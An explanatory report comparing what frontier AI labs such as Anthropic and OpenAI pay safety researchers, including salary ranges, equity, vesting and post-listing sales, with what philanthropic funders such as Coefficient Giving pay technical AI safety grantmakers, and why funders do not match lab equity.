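# Pay at frontier AI labs and pay for AI safety grantmakers

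## The two jobs and how each is paid

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, mainly by finding out what a model will do before people rely on it and training it to behave as its developers intend. Two kinds of employer compete for people who can tell good work in this field from bad. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, hire them as researchers. Philanthropic funders hire them as technical grantmakers, who judge technical proposals, recommend grants and help start new projects, most of them at nonprofits and universities. Labs pay their researchers a salary and a stake in the company, while funders pay their grantmakers a salary and benefits.

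A researcher with about three years of experience in technical AI safety could plausibly get either job. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, hires grantmakers at four grades: Senior Program Associate, Associate Program Officer, Program Officer and Senior Program Officer. Its hiring notice from late 2025, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, matches two to four years of relevant experience to the Associate Program Officer grade. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, asks for at least three years in AI safety in its posting *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, the notice for its alignment team, asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering,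 but only some familiarity with safety research.

The two jobs share only some of their requirements. A good experimentalist may be unable to tell whether a founder can run an organisation, and someone who judges research well may fail a coding interview. The difference in pay matters most for people who qualify for both jobs, as this researcher does.

### Running experiments and making grants

At Anthropic she would build and run machine learning experiments. The company's examples of typical projects include training language models to subvert its safety techniques, to test how robust they are, and testing AI debate, a method in which models argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. She would contribute text and figures to papers. Some of her results would inform Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards a more capable model needs.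 Anthropic calls this kind of research big science and puts its staff on a few large efforts, so she would study a small number of questions in depth, with many colleagues and a lot of computing power.

At Coefficient she would recommend grants and run no experiments. One rough measure of a grantmaker's output is money moved, the total of the grants they investigate and recommend in a year. The technical safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to pass $130 million in 2025, with three grantmakers.

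Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) describes how three staff members spend their time. Abbey Chaver, who funds work on AI security, splits hers about equally between meetings, research and writing. On one Tuesday, Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, had a short meeting with his manager, an hour's call with an applicant for a large grant and a couple of hours of email. After lunch he spoke to another funder about investigating a project together, then to a grantee about what would count as success, and spent two hours finishing a grant write-up. Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity, may have six to twelve grants under investigation at once. Coefficient published the piece to attract applicants, so it probably underplays the duller parts of the job. None of the three is on the technical safety team, but their tasks match those in that team's hiring notice. A technical grantmaker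 also has to judge whether a piece of research is feasible and new, and what it would add to its field.

Judging a proposal takes some research. Levin asks early on which piece of evidence would be most likely to change his mind, then gets it, for instance by calling an expert for fifteen minutes about a field he doesn't know. Then he writes up the case for whoever has to approve the grant. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). At the OpenAI Foundation, the recommendation goes to the board. Grantmakers formally only recommend grants, but Coefficient Giving expects to rely heavily on its grantmakers' views, often about entire research agendas as well as single grants.

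Much of a grantmaker's work is separate from approving or rejecting proposals. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Coefficient's AI governance team, describes how grantmakers steer and reshape the proposals they receive and renew grants to past recipients, aiming to enlarge the best ones. Renewals can be very large. Two of Coefficient's grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.

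Grantmakers also create organisations that nobody has proposed. They identify a gap in the field, look for a founder who could fill it, and help that person set up quickly. Muehlhauser reports that this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants, but that his team now does more of it because many gaps have drawn no good applications. On the technical side, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million, twelve days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

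Mistakes therefore have different consequences in the two jobs. A lab researcher who backs a bad idea loses months of her own work and perhaps her team's, while a grantmaker who backs one can lead dozens of people to work on it. A grantmaker who turns down a good idea may also never find out that it was good.

### Who funds AI safety work

Coefficient is by far the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and the couple work closely with Coefficient, which they co-founded.

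In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* said the funder expected its global catastrophic risks division, which covers biosecurity as well as AI, to make around $1 billion in grants that year. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up institutions) alone, up from $351 million in 2025. It counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Some of these commitments are spread over several years, so the cash that reaches grantees in 2026 is probably lower.

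The most useful guide to the rest of the field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the grants platform Manifund keeps up to date. The figures below come from the 1 November version. Many are best guesses, and some money is listed twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | Staff on AI safety (full-time equivalent) | Whose money, and who picks the grants |
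|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz; own staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | Holds a large stake in OpenAI; own staff and board |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | Major donors, whom its staff advise |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | Swiss nonprofit; own staff |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | More than a dozen donors; own staff |
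| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz; part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others; part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | Several donors; a single fund manager |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 2 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; own staff |

Four smaller funders (BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund) expect to give between $4 million and $11 million each. The list totals about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. Funding is even more concentrated than that share suggests, because Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and part of Lightcone's.

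The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large funders' figures. It aims to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, but that goal also covers disease research and civil society programmes. By 1 November it had published no list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which includes model safety. It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience together, so it could one day rival Coefficient.

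Someone who wants a full-time job has fewer options than the table suggests. Two of the funders rely on part-time evaluators, and another has roughly one staff member. Coefficient employs more people on AI safety than all the others in the table combined, so its pay scale strongly influences what a technical grantmaker can expect to earn.

### The parts of a pay package

Anthropic offers its full-time staff a base salary, equity, benefits and, in some cases, incentive pay. A made-up company with small round numbers is enough to show how such a package works.

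The company offers the researcher a fixed base salary of $100,000 and a bonus of $10,000 if she meets her targets. It also offers equity, which is pay in the form of a stake in the employer. She is offered 400 restricted stock units (RSUs) when one share is worth $100. An RSU is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once the employee has met certain conditions, usually a length of service. Her units vest, meaning she earns them, over four years, with 100 vesting at the end of each year. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 100 units and loses the other 300. At the share price on the grant date, the equity is worth $10,000 a year and the whole package, including the bonus, is worth $120,000 a year.

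If the share price then doubles to $200, each year's 100 units are worth $20,000, even without a raise. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price that the company fixes on the day of the grant. If she had 400 options at $100 instead of the RSUs, she would pay $100 for each $200 share and gain $10,000 on each year's 100 options. If the price fell to $80, a year's RSUs would still be worth $8,000, but the options would be worth nothing. Options do best for people who join early, when the fixed price is low.

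While the company stays private, she cannot sell her shares on an exchange. She may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised chance for staff to sell some of their shares. If she holds 200 shares after two years, and the company arranges an offer at $200 a share and lets each person sell up to a fifth of their holding, she can sell 40 shares for $8,000 and keep 160.

Later the company lists on the stock market, and the price on the first day is $250. Those 160 shares are now worth $40,000, but she is in a lock-up, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. When it ends six months later, the price has dropped to $150, and she gets $24,000 before tax.

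The company's accounts don't reflect these swings. Its stock-based compensation expense, the accounting cost of equity granted to staff, is based on the equity's value on the day of the grant. For her that is $40,000 over four years, whatever she finally receives, so estimates of lab pay based on company accounts can be far from what employees end up with. Some labs also match donations, promising to add company shares or money to what an employee gives to charity. Anthropic lists an optional match for gifts of equity among its benefits.

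### Why a foundation has no shares to give

A funder can offer a salary and a bonus, but equity is harder. A share is a claim on a company's earnings, and American charities with 501(c)(3) status, the usual form of tax exemption, may not hand out such claims. The IRS states in *Inurement/private benefit* that no part of a charity's net earnings may "inure to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual". The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in a frontier lab, but that stake is the charity's property, so joining the Foundation does not make a program officer a part-owner of OpenAI.

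Tax law alone does not determine whether Coefficient can offer its staff equity. Its US staff typically work for Coefficient Giving LLC, which is not a 501(c)(3) organisation, and a limited liability company can have owners who share in its profits. But Coefficient has no business whose value could multiply, because its work is to give away money from Good Ventures and other donors. It sometimes acquires shares by investing in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity. Manifund reports that by default Coefficient and Good Ventures donate this equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that no financial interest influences their funding of AI policy. Giving the shares to grantmakers instead would recreate the conflict of interest. A funder that wanted to match a lab's equity would have to pay the equivalent in cash.

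The researcher is therefore choosing between a salary and a salary plus a claim of uncertain value. The size of the gap depends heavily on how she values that claim and how much of it she expects to be able to sell. The purpose of the grantmaking work, influence over a whole field and flexible hours may offset some or all of the gap. Economists call the part offset by such features a compensating differential. If pay draws most of the people who can judge technical research into the labs, fewer are left to decide where well over a billion dollars a year should go, and some kinds of research may go unfunded because no one at a funder can assess them.

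## What frontier labs pay safety researchers

Labs list salary ranges in their job postings but rarely say how much equity they offer. Anthropic's salaries are therefore easy to find, but estimating its equity grants requires combining information from company filings and press reports.

### Advertised salaries

In January 2026, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 a year, before equity, for a research engineer or scientist on its alignment team in San Francisco. By 12 March it had raised the range to $350,000 to $500,000 for the same duties and requirements. The top rose by 47% and the bottom by only 11%, which suggests that Anthropic now uses one job posting to hire people at quite different levels of seniority. A researcher with three years of experience would probably be paid in the lower half of the range. The March posting also omits an earlier line about possible incentive pay, so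 part of the increase may replace bonuses.

In January, Anthropic offered £250,000 to £270,000 for the London version of the job, or about $333,000 to $360,000 at $1.33 to the pound, which was slightly more than it offered in San Francisco. But it was hiring in London only for AI control and for stress-testing its alignment methods, and it warned applicants that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit.

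OpenAI has offered a higher salary, but for a much more senior job. Around the end of 2025, it advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from AI, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Ordinary safety researchers there presumably get lower salaries. Anthropic's range may also be a poor guide to pay at other labs, such as Google DeepMind and Meta.

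Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on its advertised range. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel between July and September 2026, of which about $1.1 billion was the accounting cost of equity. The remaining $600 million or so works out at about $460,000 a year for each of its 5,300 employees. That figure includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, and covers everyone from administrators to executives. Even so, it suggests that a salary of $350,000 or more is fairly normal at Anthropic.

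### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its equity to list on the stock market. It published its prospectus (an S-1, in American regulators' terms) on 26 October 2026. An amendment on 2 November supplied most of the missing figures, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. The prospectus gives mostly totals for staff equity, with individual figures only for directors and top executives.

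At the end of September, 1.03 billion RSUs and options on 1.77 billion shares were outstanding, NDTV Profit (2026) reported from the filing. Options granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Executives received options at $2.38 in June 2025 and at $17.66 in February 2026, Financial Express (2026) reports. Since the average exercise price across all outstanding options is only $2.91, few can date from 2026, and most were probably granted by the middle of 2025. People who joined later are more likely to hold RSUs.

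The table below adds the prices investors paid and two estimates from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). All figures are adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in September 2026.

| Date | Price per share | What the price refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | $0.52 | Average exercise price of staff options |
| 2024 | $1.30 | Average exercise price of that year's options |
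| March 2025 | $5.61 | Funding round |
| June 2025 | $2.38 | Exercise price of executives' options |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | Funding round |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | Value used for share awards in the prospectus |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | Funding round |
| April 2026 | $25.91 | Tender offer |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | Funding round |
| After June 2026 | About $64 | Implied by new RSU grants |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 | Implied by a donation match |
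| 18 November 2026 | $83 | Offer price at the listing |

The price seems to fall in June 2025 because the table mixes two kinds of price. Investors in a funding round usually buy shares with extra rights. The board sets a lower value for ordinary shares, partly because they are hard to sell, and staff options use that value as their exercise price. The gap benefits employees, since someone who received options in June 2025 could buy shares for less than half of what investors had paid three months earlier.

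Protos calculated the two estimates by dividing dollar values by share counts. The board granted about 91 million RSUs worth $5.8 billion after June, or $64 each. The company also recorded a $2 billion expense for matching employees' gifts of shares to charity, which it settled with about 28 million shares, or roughly $71 each. The prospectus provides another check on the September figure. Option holders then had paper gains of $119 billion on 1.77 billion options, or about $67 per option. Adding the average exercise price gives a share value of about $70.

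Anthropic's share price has moved sharply in both directions since the listing. The shares opened at $111.50, fell as low as $73.85 and closed at just over $121 on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that they last traded at $126 a day later. These prices are a poor guide to what a researcher will receive over four years of vesting.

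### The $44 million average

At the time of the listing, press reports put the average Anthropic employee's equity at nearly $44 million. NDTV Profit reached this figure by adding the options to the RSUs, valuing all 2.8 billion shares at $83 each and dividing the resulting $232.5 billion by 5,300 employees. It warned that this was a mathematical average and did not account for the price employees must pay to exercise their options.

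Exercise prices lower the average only slightly, to about $43 million. Exercising every option would cost about $5 billion, at a mean price of $2.91 a share.

Vesting matters much more. None of the 1.03 billion RSUs in the calculation had met their service condition when the company listed, so their holders still had to stay to earn them. Of the $119 billion in paper gains on options at the end of September, about $73 billion was on vested options. Counting only vested options, at $83 a share, leaves roughly $87 billion, or about $16 million per employee. Former employees hold some of those options, so the average for current staff is lower. But the calculation leaves out shares that staff already own from exercising options earlier.

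Early staff cause the largest distortion. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Its headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which implies that it had about 2,000 employees a year before it reached 5,300. Most current employees therefore joined after the cheapest options had been granted. Holdings are also uneven. For example, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, about 0.8% of all the options now outstanding.

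Joining early could affect pay more than seniority. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, managing tasks such as calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity, which it called a major part of the pay. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, said early staff in very junior roles should do better than people who joined in very senior ones just before the listing.

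Hill also estimates that about 600 employees hold over $100 million each in equity, 2,800 hold over $10 million and 5,100 hold over $1 million, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). If that is right, the median employee has a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. But Hill's count implies that at least 800 people hired after September 2025 hold over $10 million each, which seems high.

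Sacra, a research firm, more cautiously estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Hill appears to count unvested equity too, which would explain much of the difference. Both firms used models built from public information, and Reuters could not verify either result. Neither firm gave a separate figure for safety researchers.

### What the accounts leave out

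A second average uses the stock-based compensation expense in Anthropic's accounts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that this expense was $1.2 billion for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. Doubling the 2026 figure to cover a full year and dividing it by 5,300 employees gives about $830,000 per employee.

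This number is too low because it leaves out the RSUs. Most of them required employees to complete a period of service, usually four years for the full grant, and the company to get its listing under way. Until the listing looked probable in accounting terms, Anthropic recorded no expense for these RSUs, even though employees were already working towards them.

If the listing had closed on 30 June, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion of the omitted expense at once, for work already done. By 30 September that sum had grown to $8.2 billion, with a further $24.1 billion to be recorded over about two years, according to the Spanish technology site Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* (2026). The company had recorded only about $3.3 billion in total stock expense in the first nine months of 2026.

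Adding the $8.2 billion to the $24.1 billion gives about $32 billion, roughly what Anthropic's outstanding RSUs were worth when the company granted them. That is about $6.1 million per employee, or $1.5 million a year if the units vest over four years. This estimate excludes most of the later rise in the share price, so it is closer to the value of an offer when someone accepts it.

It is still an average across a very mixed workforce. The three executives whose awards the prospectus lists received only about 1% of the RSUs, so they barely affect the average, but large grants to other senior staff may well pull it up. Some employees also hold several overlapping grants. A typical safety researcher could easily receive much less than $1.5 million a year, though probably more than someone in a support role. Anthropic has not published grant sizes by job.

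### Selling the shares

Before the listing, employees could turn equity into cash only when Anthropic arranged a sale. In 2025 it offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had been with the company for at least two years. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million, at the price investors had paid that March. The Decoder reported these terms in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, citing The Information. The prospectus confirms that a buyback took place in June 2025.

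The next sale was much larger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the plan in February 2026, citing a person familiar with it. The prospectus later gave the result, which IBTimes UK reports as 179.9 million shares sold for about $4.66 billion in April. Sellers included the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, so the total does not show what an ordinary employee received. People whose equity was all in RSUs would normally have had nothing to sell, because the units could not become shares before the listing. Those who sold in April received $25.91 per share, compared with a price of $83 seven months later.

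The listing had an unusually loose lock-up for most staff. Companies often stop employees from selling shares for three to six months after going public. Anthropic let everyone except the founders sell up to 10% of their holding on the first day of trading, and will let them sell another 35% after it publishes its results for 2026. An employee with $5 million in eligible shares could have sold $500,000 worth on the first day, before tax.

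The remaining restrictions end in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists more than twenty dates on which different groups of shareholders may sell. The last date is no later than a year after the prospectus. The seven founders must generally wait until then, although they can transfer up to 29% of their holdings after about six months.

Most employees will not be able to sell freely even after the lock-up. Once they have used their first two opportunities to sell, they must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. American rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling under it, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. Other large technology companies usually reserve these plans for executives.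 The policy lets Anthropic share sensitive information with its staff more freely, but employees cannot react quickly when the price moves.

### Equity at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known pay figure is an average of about $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000. The Wall Street Journal reported it in late 2025 from leaked documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The Journal found that this was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they listed. OpenAI also told investors it expected total stock-based compensation to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030. The company declined to comment, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

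The accounts of OpenAI's British company are firmer evidence because the company filed them. It employed 110 people on average in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Most of that cost was £87.3 million in wages and £168 million in share awards, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

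The British equity figure, about $2 million per person, makes the leaked average look believable. The wages are harder to interpret because they are about three times what Anthropic offered alignment researchers in London a few months later. They may include large bonuses or reflect unusually senior staff. With only 110 people, a few very large packages could raise the average a lot. Neither source separates safety researchers from other staff, and both report only the accounting cost of equity.

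OpenAI has also made its equity less risky for new hires. Employees used to wait six months before any of it vested, so someone who left after five months got no equity. Around the end of 2025, the company told staff it would end that wait. Rao had to work at Anthropic for a year before the first quarter of his options vested. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market, so its staff still depend on tender offers to sell them.

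### Offers to star researchers

The most widely reported AI pay packages are far larger than any of these averages. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to hire senior people from rival labs. Jacobs reports that some of his offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a very few up to $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI responded by giving some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few of which were worth millions.

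These offers are a poor guide to what a safety researcher can expect. Meta was competing for a small number of people with a record of building leading AI models. The press accounts also describe what Meta offered, which may differ from what anyone accepted. The offers can still affect pay for ordinary hires, because a lab that raises pay to keep its best-known researchers may have to raise it for their colleagues too.

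Equity for new hires at Anthropic may also be less generous than it was before the listing. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, expects the company to reserve equity grants at hiring for top talent from now on, The Business Times reports. An alignment researcher with three years of experience might still qualify, but her shares would start at the market price, and she could not count on gains like those of people who joined in 2024.

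## What funders pay technical grantmakers, and why they do not match the labs

Grantmakers' pay is easier to establish than lab pay because funders advertise salaries and don't offer equity on top of them. Coefficient Giving's salaries matter most because it is the largest employer among the funders.

### Coefficient Giving's pay scale

Coefficient Giving lists its rates for technical grantmakers in *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the notice for a hiring round that closed in November 2025. Its rates for the other catastrophic-risk teams, which work on subjects such as AI governance and biosecurity, are in *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (May 2026). Rates for its new policy team in Washington, D.C., are in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which closed in August 2026. All figures below are total annual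 starting pay, including a retirement contribution.

| Grade | Technical AI safety, November 2025 | Other catastrophic-risk teams, May 2026 | U.S. AI policy, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | $126,234–$171,039 | $151,800–$189,000 | $189,000 |
| Associate Program Officer | $172,389–$233,576 | $204,500–$254,000 | $254,000 |
| Program Officer | Not advertised | $225,000–$280,000 | $280,000 |
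| Senior Program Officer | $211,624–$286,737 | $257,000–$319,500 | Not advertised |

For grades that appear in both the first and second rounds, the top of the pay range rose by 9% to 11% and the bottom by 19% to 21%. The rounds covered different teams, so this is only weak evidence that technical grantmakers' pay has risen too.

Part of each total goes into a 401(k), an American employer-sponsored retirement account. Coefficient Giving contributes 15% of base salary whether or not the employee saves anything. For a Grants Associate, a lower-paid post it advertised in early 2026, that was $16,132 on top of a salary of $107,547. The contribution was capped at $23,000 in the 2025 round and $24,500 in 2026, so most grantmakers get well under 15%. An Associate Program Officer on the policy team gets $24,500 in retirement money and a salary of $229,500, which is the figure to compare with a lab's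 advertised salary. Staff outside the United States receive the whole total as take-home salary.

In the 2025 round, Coefficient Giving offered technical grantmakers more within a grade for living in the San Francisco Bay Area and for having a strong background in AI research. It did not publish the size of either increase, but a second notice allows an estimate. *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, from December 2025, gives only Bay Area rates, so its ranges reflect technical background alone. The top of each range is 25% above the bottom. In the technical safety round, where location varied too, the top is about 35% above the bottom. Both notices have the same maximum for a Senior Program Officer, to the cent, so they probably share a scale. If they do, a strong research background added 25% to pay and living in the Bay Area added about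 8%.

The researcher with three years of experience who could also get a job at Anthropic would have started at about $172,000 as an Associate Program Officer, before any adjustment for location or research. The location adjustment alone would have raised this to $187,000, and the research adjustment alone to $215,000. With both, she would have received about $234,000, including $211,000 in salary.

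The premium for a research background may have shrunk since then. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* (January 2026) listed $193,999 for a remote Program Officer, with more for those in the Bay Area or Washington. In May 2026 Coefficient varied pay by team and location, with no mention of technical background. By August it was offering a Program Officer in policy $280,000. Eight months earlier, the published maximum for a Program Officer in the Bay Area with a strong AI research background was $255,075. Coefficient may have raised its whole scale, or it may now pay policy specialists a premium. If technical grantmakers' pay has at least kept level with the policy team's, the researcher could now expect $254,000 or more.

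### Pay above the scale

Coefficient may pay some candidates more than its published ranges. In both of its technical notices from late 2025, it wrote that pay for exceptional candidates "could be materially higher", and it encouraged people with concerns about pay to apply anyway and talk to its recruiters. It did not give an upper limit or say how often it makes exceptions. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, a blog post about hiring at mission-driven organisations, puts the pay of Senior Program Officers at Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) at $250,000 to $400,000, but cites no source. If that range is right, some of them earned far more than the advertised maximum of $286,737.

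Coefficient also pays some other specialists more than its grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* (April 2026) offered $319,500 in the Bay Area for someone to advise major donors. Coefficient wanted someone with a Program Officer's expertise, but the pay equalled the top of the May 2026 range for Senior Program Officers. It added that "we don't want pay or title to be a blocker".

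The highest published rates are for research on strategy. Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, a June 2026 advert reproduced by the job board DailyRemote, offers $280,000 for a Research Officer and $319,500 to $416,000 for senior researchers and research directors, with 10% less for anyone outside San Francisco and Washington. They would study questions such as how fast Coefficient should spend its money and which new technologies could be decisive. The senior range starts at the top of the grantmakers' scale. Without the retirement money, the highest salary in the senior range is $391,500. That is within the range Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers in March 2026, but Coefficient's job is for a much more senior person.

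### Other funders

The OpenAI Foundation offers the closest equivalent to a technical grantmaking job at Coefficient. Its post for a program officer in model safety, open until the end of September 2026, has a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000. The foundation offers the same base salary for *Program Officer, AI Resources*, a post for generalists with technical judgment. Its senior post, *Program Director, Formal Methods*, pays more but requires the equivalent of five to ten years or more in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended.

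Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and makes its own grants, has published pay rates for AI grantmakers in policy and general roles. *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* gives the rates for June 2025, and *US AI Policy Grantmaker* gives those for June 2026. In summer 2025, the listings site data.org carried Longview's *AI Programme Director*, a post to lead the whole AI grantmaking strategy.

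| Funder and post | Date | Annual pay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, Programme Associate | June 2025 | $115,500–$154,000 | Salary and retirement |
| Longview, Programme Officer | June 2025 | $154,000–$187,000 | Salary and retirement |
| Longview, AI Programme Director | August 2025 | $160,000–$195,000 | Listed as salary |
| Longview, policy grantmaker, any level | June 2026 | $132,000–$264,000 or more | Salary and retirement |
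| OpenAI Foundation, program officer | September 2026 | $220,000–$300,000 | Base salary |
| OpenAI Foundation, programme director | 2026 | $300,000–$370,000 | Base salary |

Longview used to pay much less than Coefficient. In August 2025 it advertised up to $195,000 for the head of its AI programme. Three months later Coefficient was offering up to $234,000 for an Associate Program Officer. Longview has since narrowed the difference, at least for senior people. It was growing fast and probably had to pay more to find staff. It directed over $70 million in 2025 and aimed to direct about $200 million in 2026, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*.

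The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient are closer in pay. Someone with three years of experience would presumably start near the bottom of the Foundation's range, at $220,000 or a little more, while Coefficient's policy team pays an Associate Program Officer $229,500. The Foundation could easily outbid Coefficient with its promised $25 billion but hasn't, which suggests that a shortage of money isn't the reason for low pay.

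Large traditional foundations may pay more than any of these. The post on mid-career talent claims that the Gates Foundation pays like a pharmaceutical company, sometimes in the millions, and that the Ford Foundation is similar. It also puts the pay of the chief executive of CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, at over $800,000. It gives no sources, and such sums presumably go to executives and the most senior specialists. American private foundations have to report the pay of their leaders and their five best-paid other employees in public tax returns, so anyone can check the claims about Gates and Ford. Mid-level program officers rarely make the top five, so the returns are less useful for finding their pay.

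### What the law forbids

American law only loosely limits what a charity can pay. A 501(c)(3) organisation must keep pay "reasonable" or risk losing its tax exemption. The regulations define reasonable pay as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances, and they allow comparisons with businesses as well as charities. To protect itself, a charity usually has board members with no personal stake review what comparable employers offer, approve the pay and record their reasons. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* calls this paperwork additional overhead but "not a major hindrance", even for salaries in the top tenth of the market.

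The tax penalties for excessive pay mostly apply to insiders. Under section 4958 of the tax code, a person with substantial influence over a public charity who accepts excessive pay owes a tax of 25% of the excess, plus another 200% if they don't repay the excess in time. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter self-dealing rules under section 4941. These ban most transactions between a foundation and its insiders, such as its managers and large donors, even on fair terms, but allow reasonable pay for personal services the foundation needs. A program officer who only recommends grants will often not count as an insider under either section.

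A charity could probably defend paying a technical grantmaker $400,000, especially if it could show that she had offers at that level. Matching a lab's equity as well would be harder to defend, because the test is based on pay for similar services, and labs pay researchers to build models and run experiments. A charity that offered a million dollars a year for reviewing proposals would struggle to find another employer that pays as much for the same work.

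Most of this doesn't apply directly to Coefficient's American grantmakers, because their usual employer is its LLC, not a charity. Tax law could still affect their pay indirectly. For instance, if a foundation paid the company for services, it could not use that arrangement to overpay the foundation's insiders. But no rule requires the company to pay its staff as a charity would.

Coefficient's job adverts are the best evidence that charity law isn't what holds down grantmakers' pay. Its researchers typically work for its 501(c)(3) arm, and its grantmakers for the LLC. If the legal limit were binding, the researchers would earn less than the grantmakers. But at the middle level in Washington, a Research Officer and a Program Officer both get $280,000, and at the top the charity offers almost $100,000 more than the LLC. The comparison at the top is rough, because a research director may well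 be more senior than any Senior Program Officer. Even so, Coefficient evidently believes that a charity can lawfully pay $416,000.

The arrangement puts grantmakers with large student debts at a further disadvantage to the charity's researchers, one that doesn't appear in their salaries. Work for a 501(c)(3) organisation usually counts towards public service loan forgiveness, a federal programme that cancels the rest of a student loan after ten years of payments. Coefficient warns applicants that jobs at the LLC are unlikely to qualify.

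### Why cash is a poor substitute for shares

The lack of equity is a firmer constraint, since a funder has no valuable shares of its own to give. But Coefficient's LLC could pay extra cash or promise a bonus to people who stay for four years, so offering no substitute for equity is a choice.

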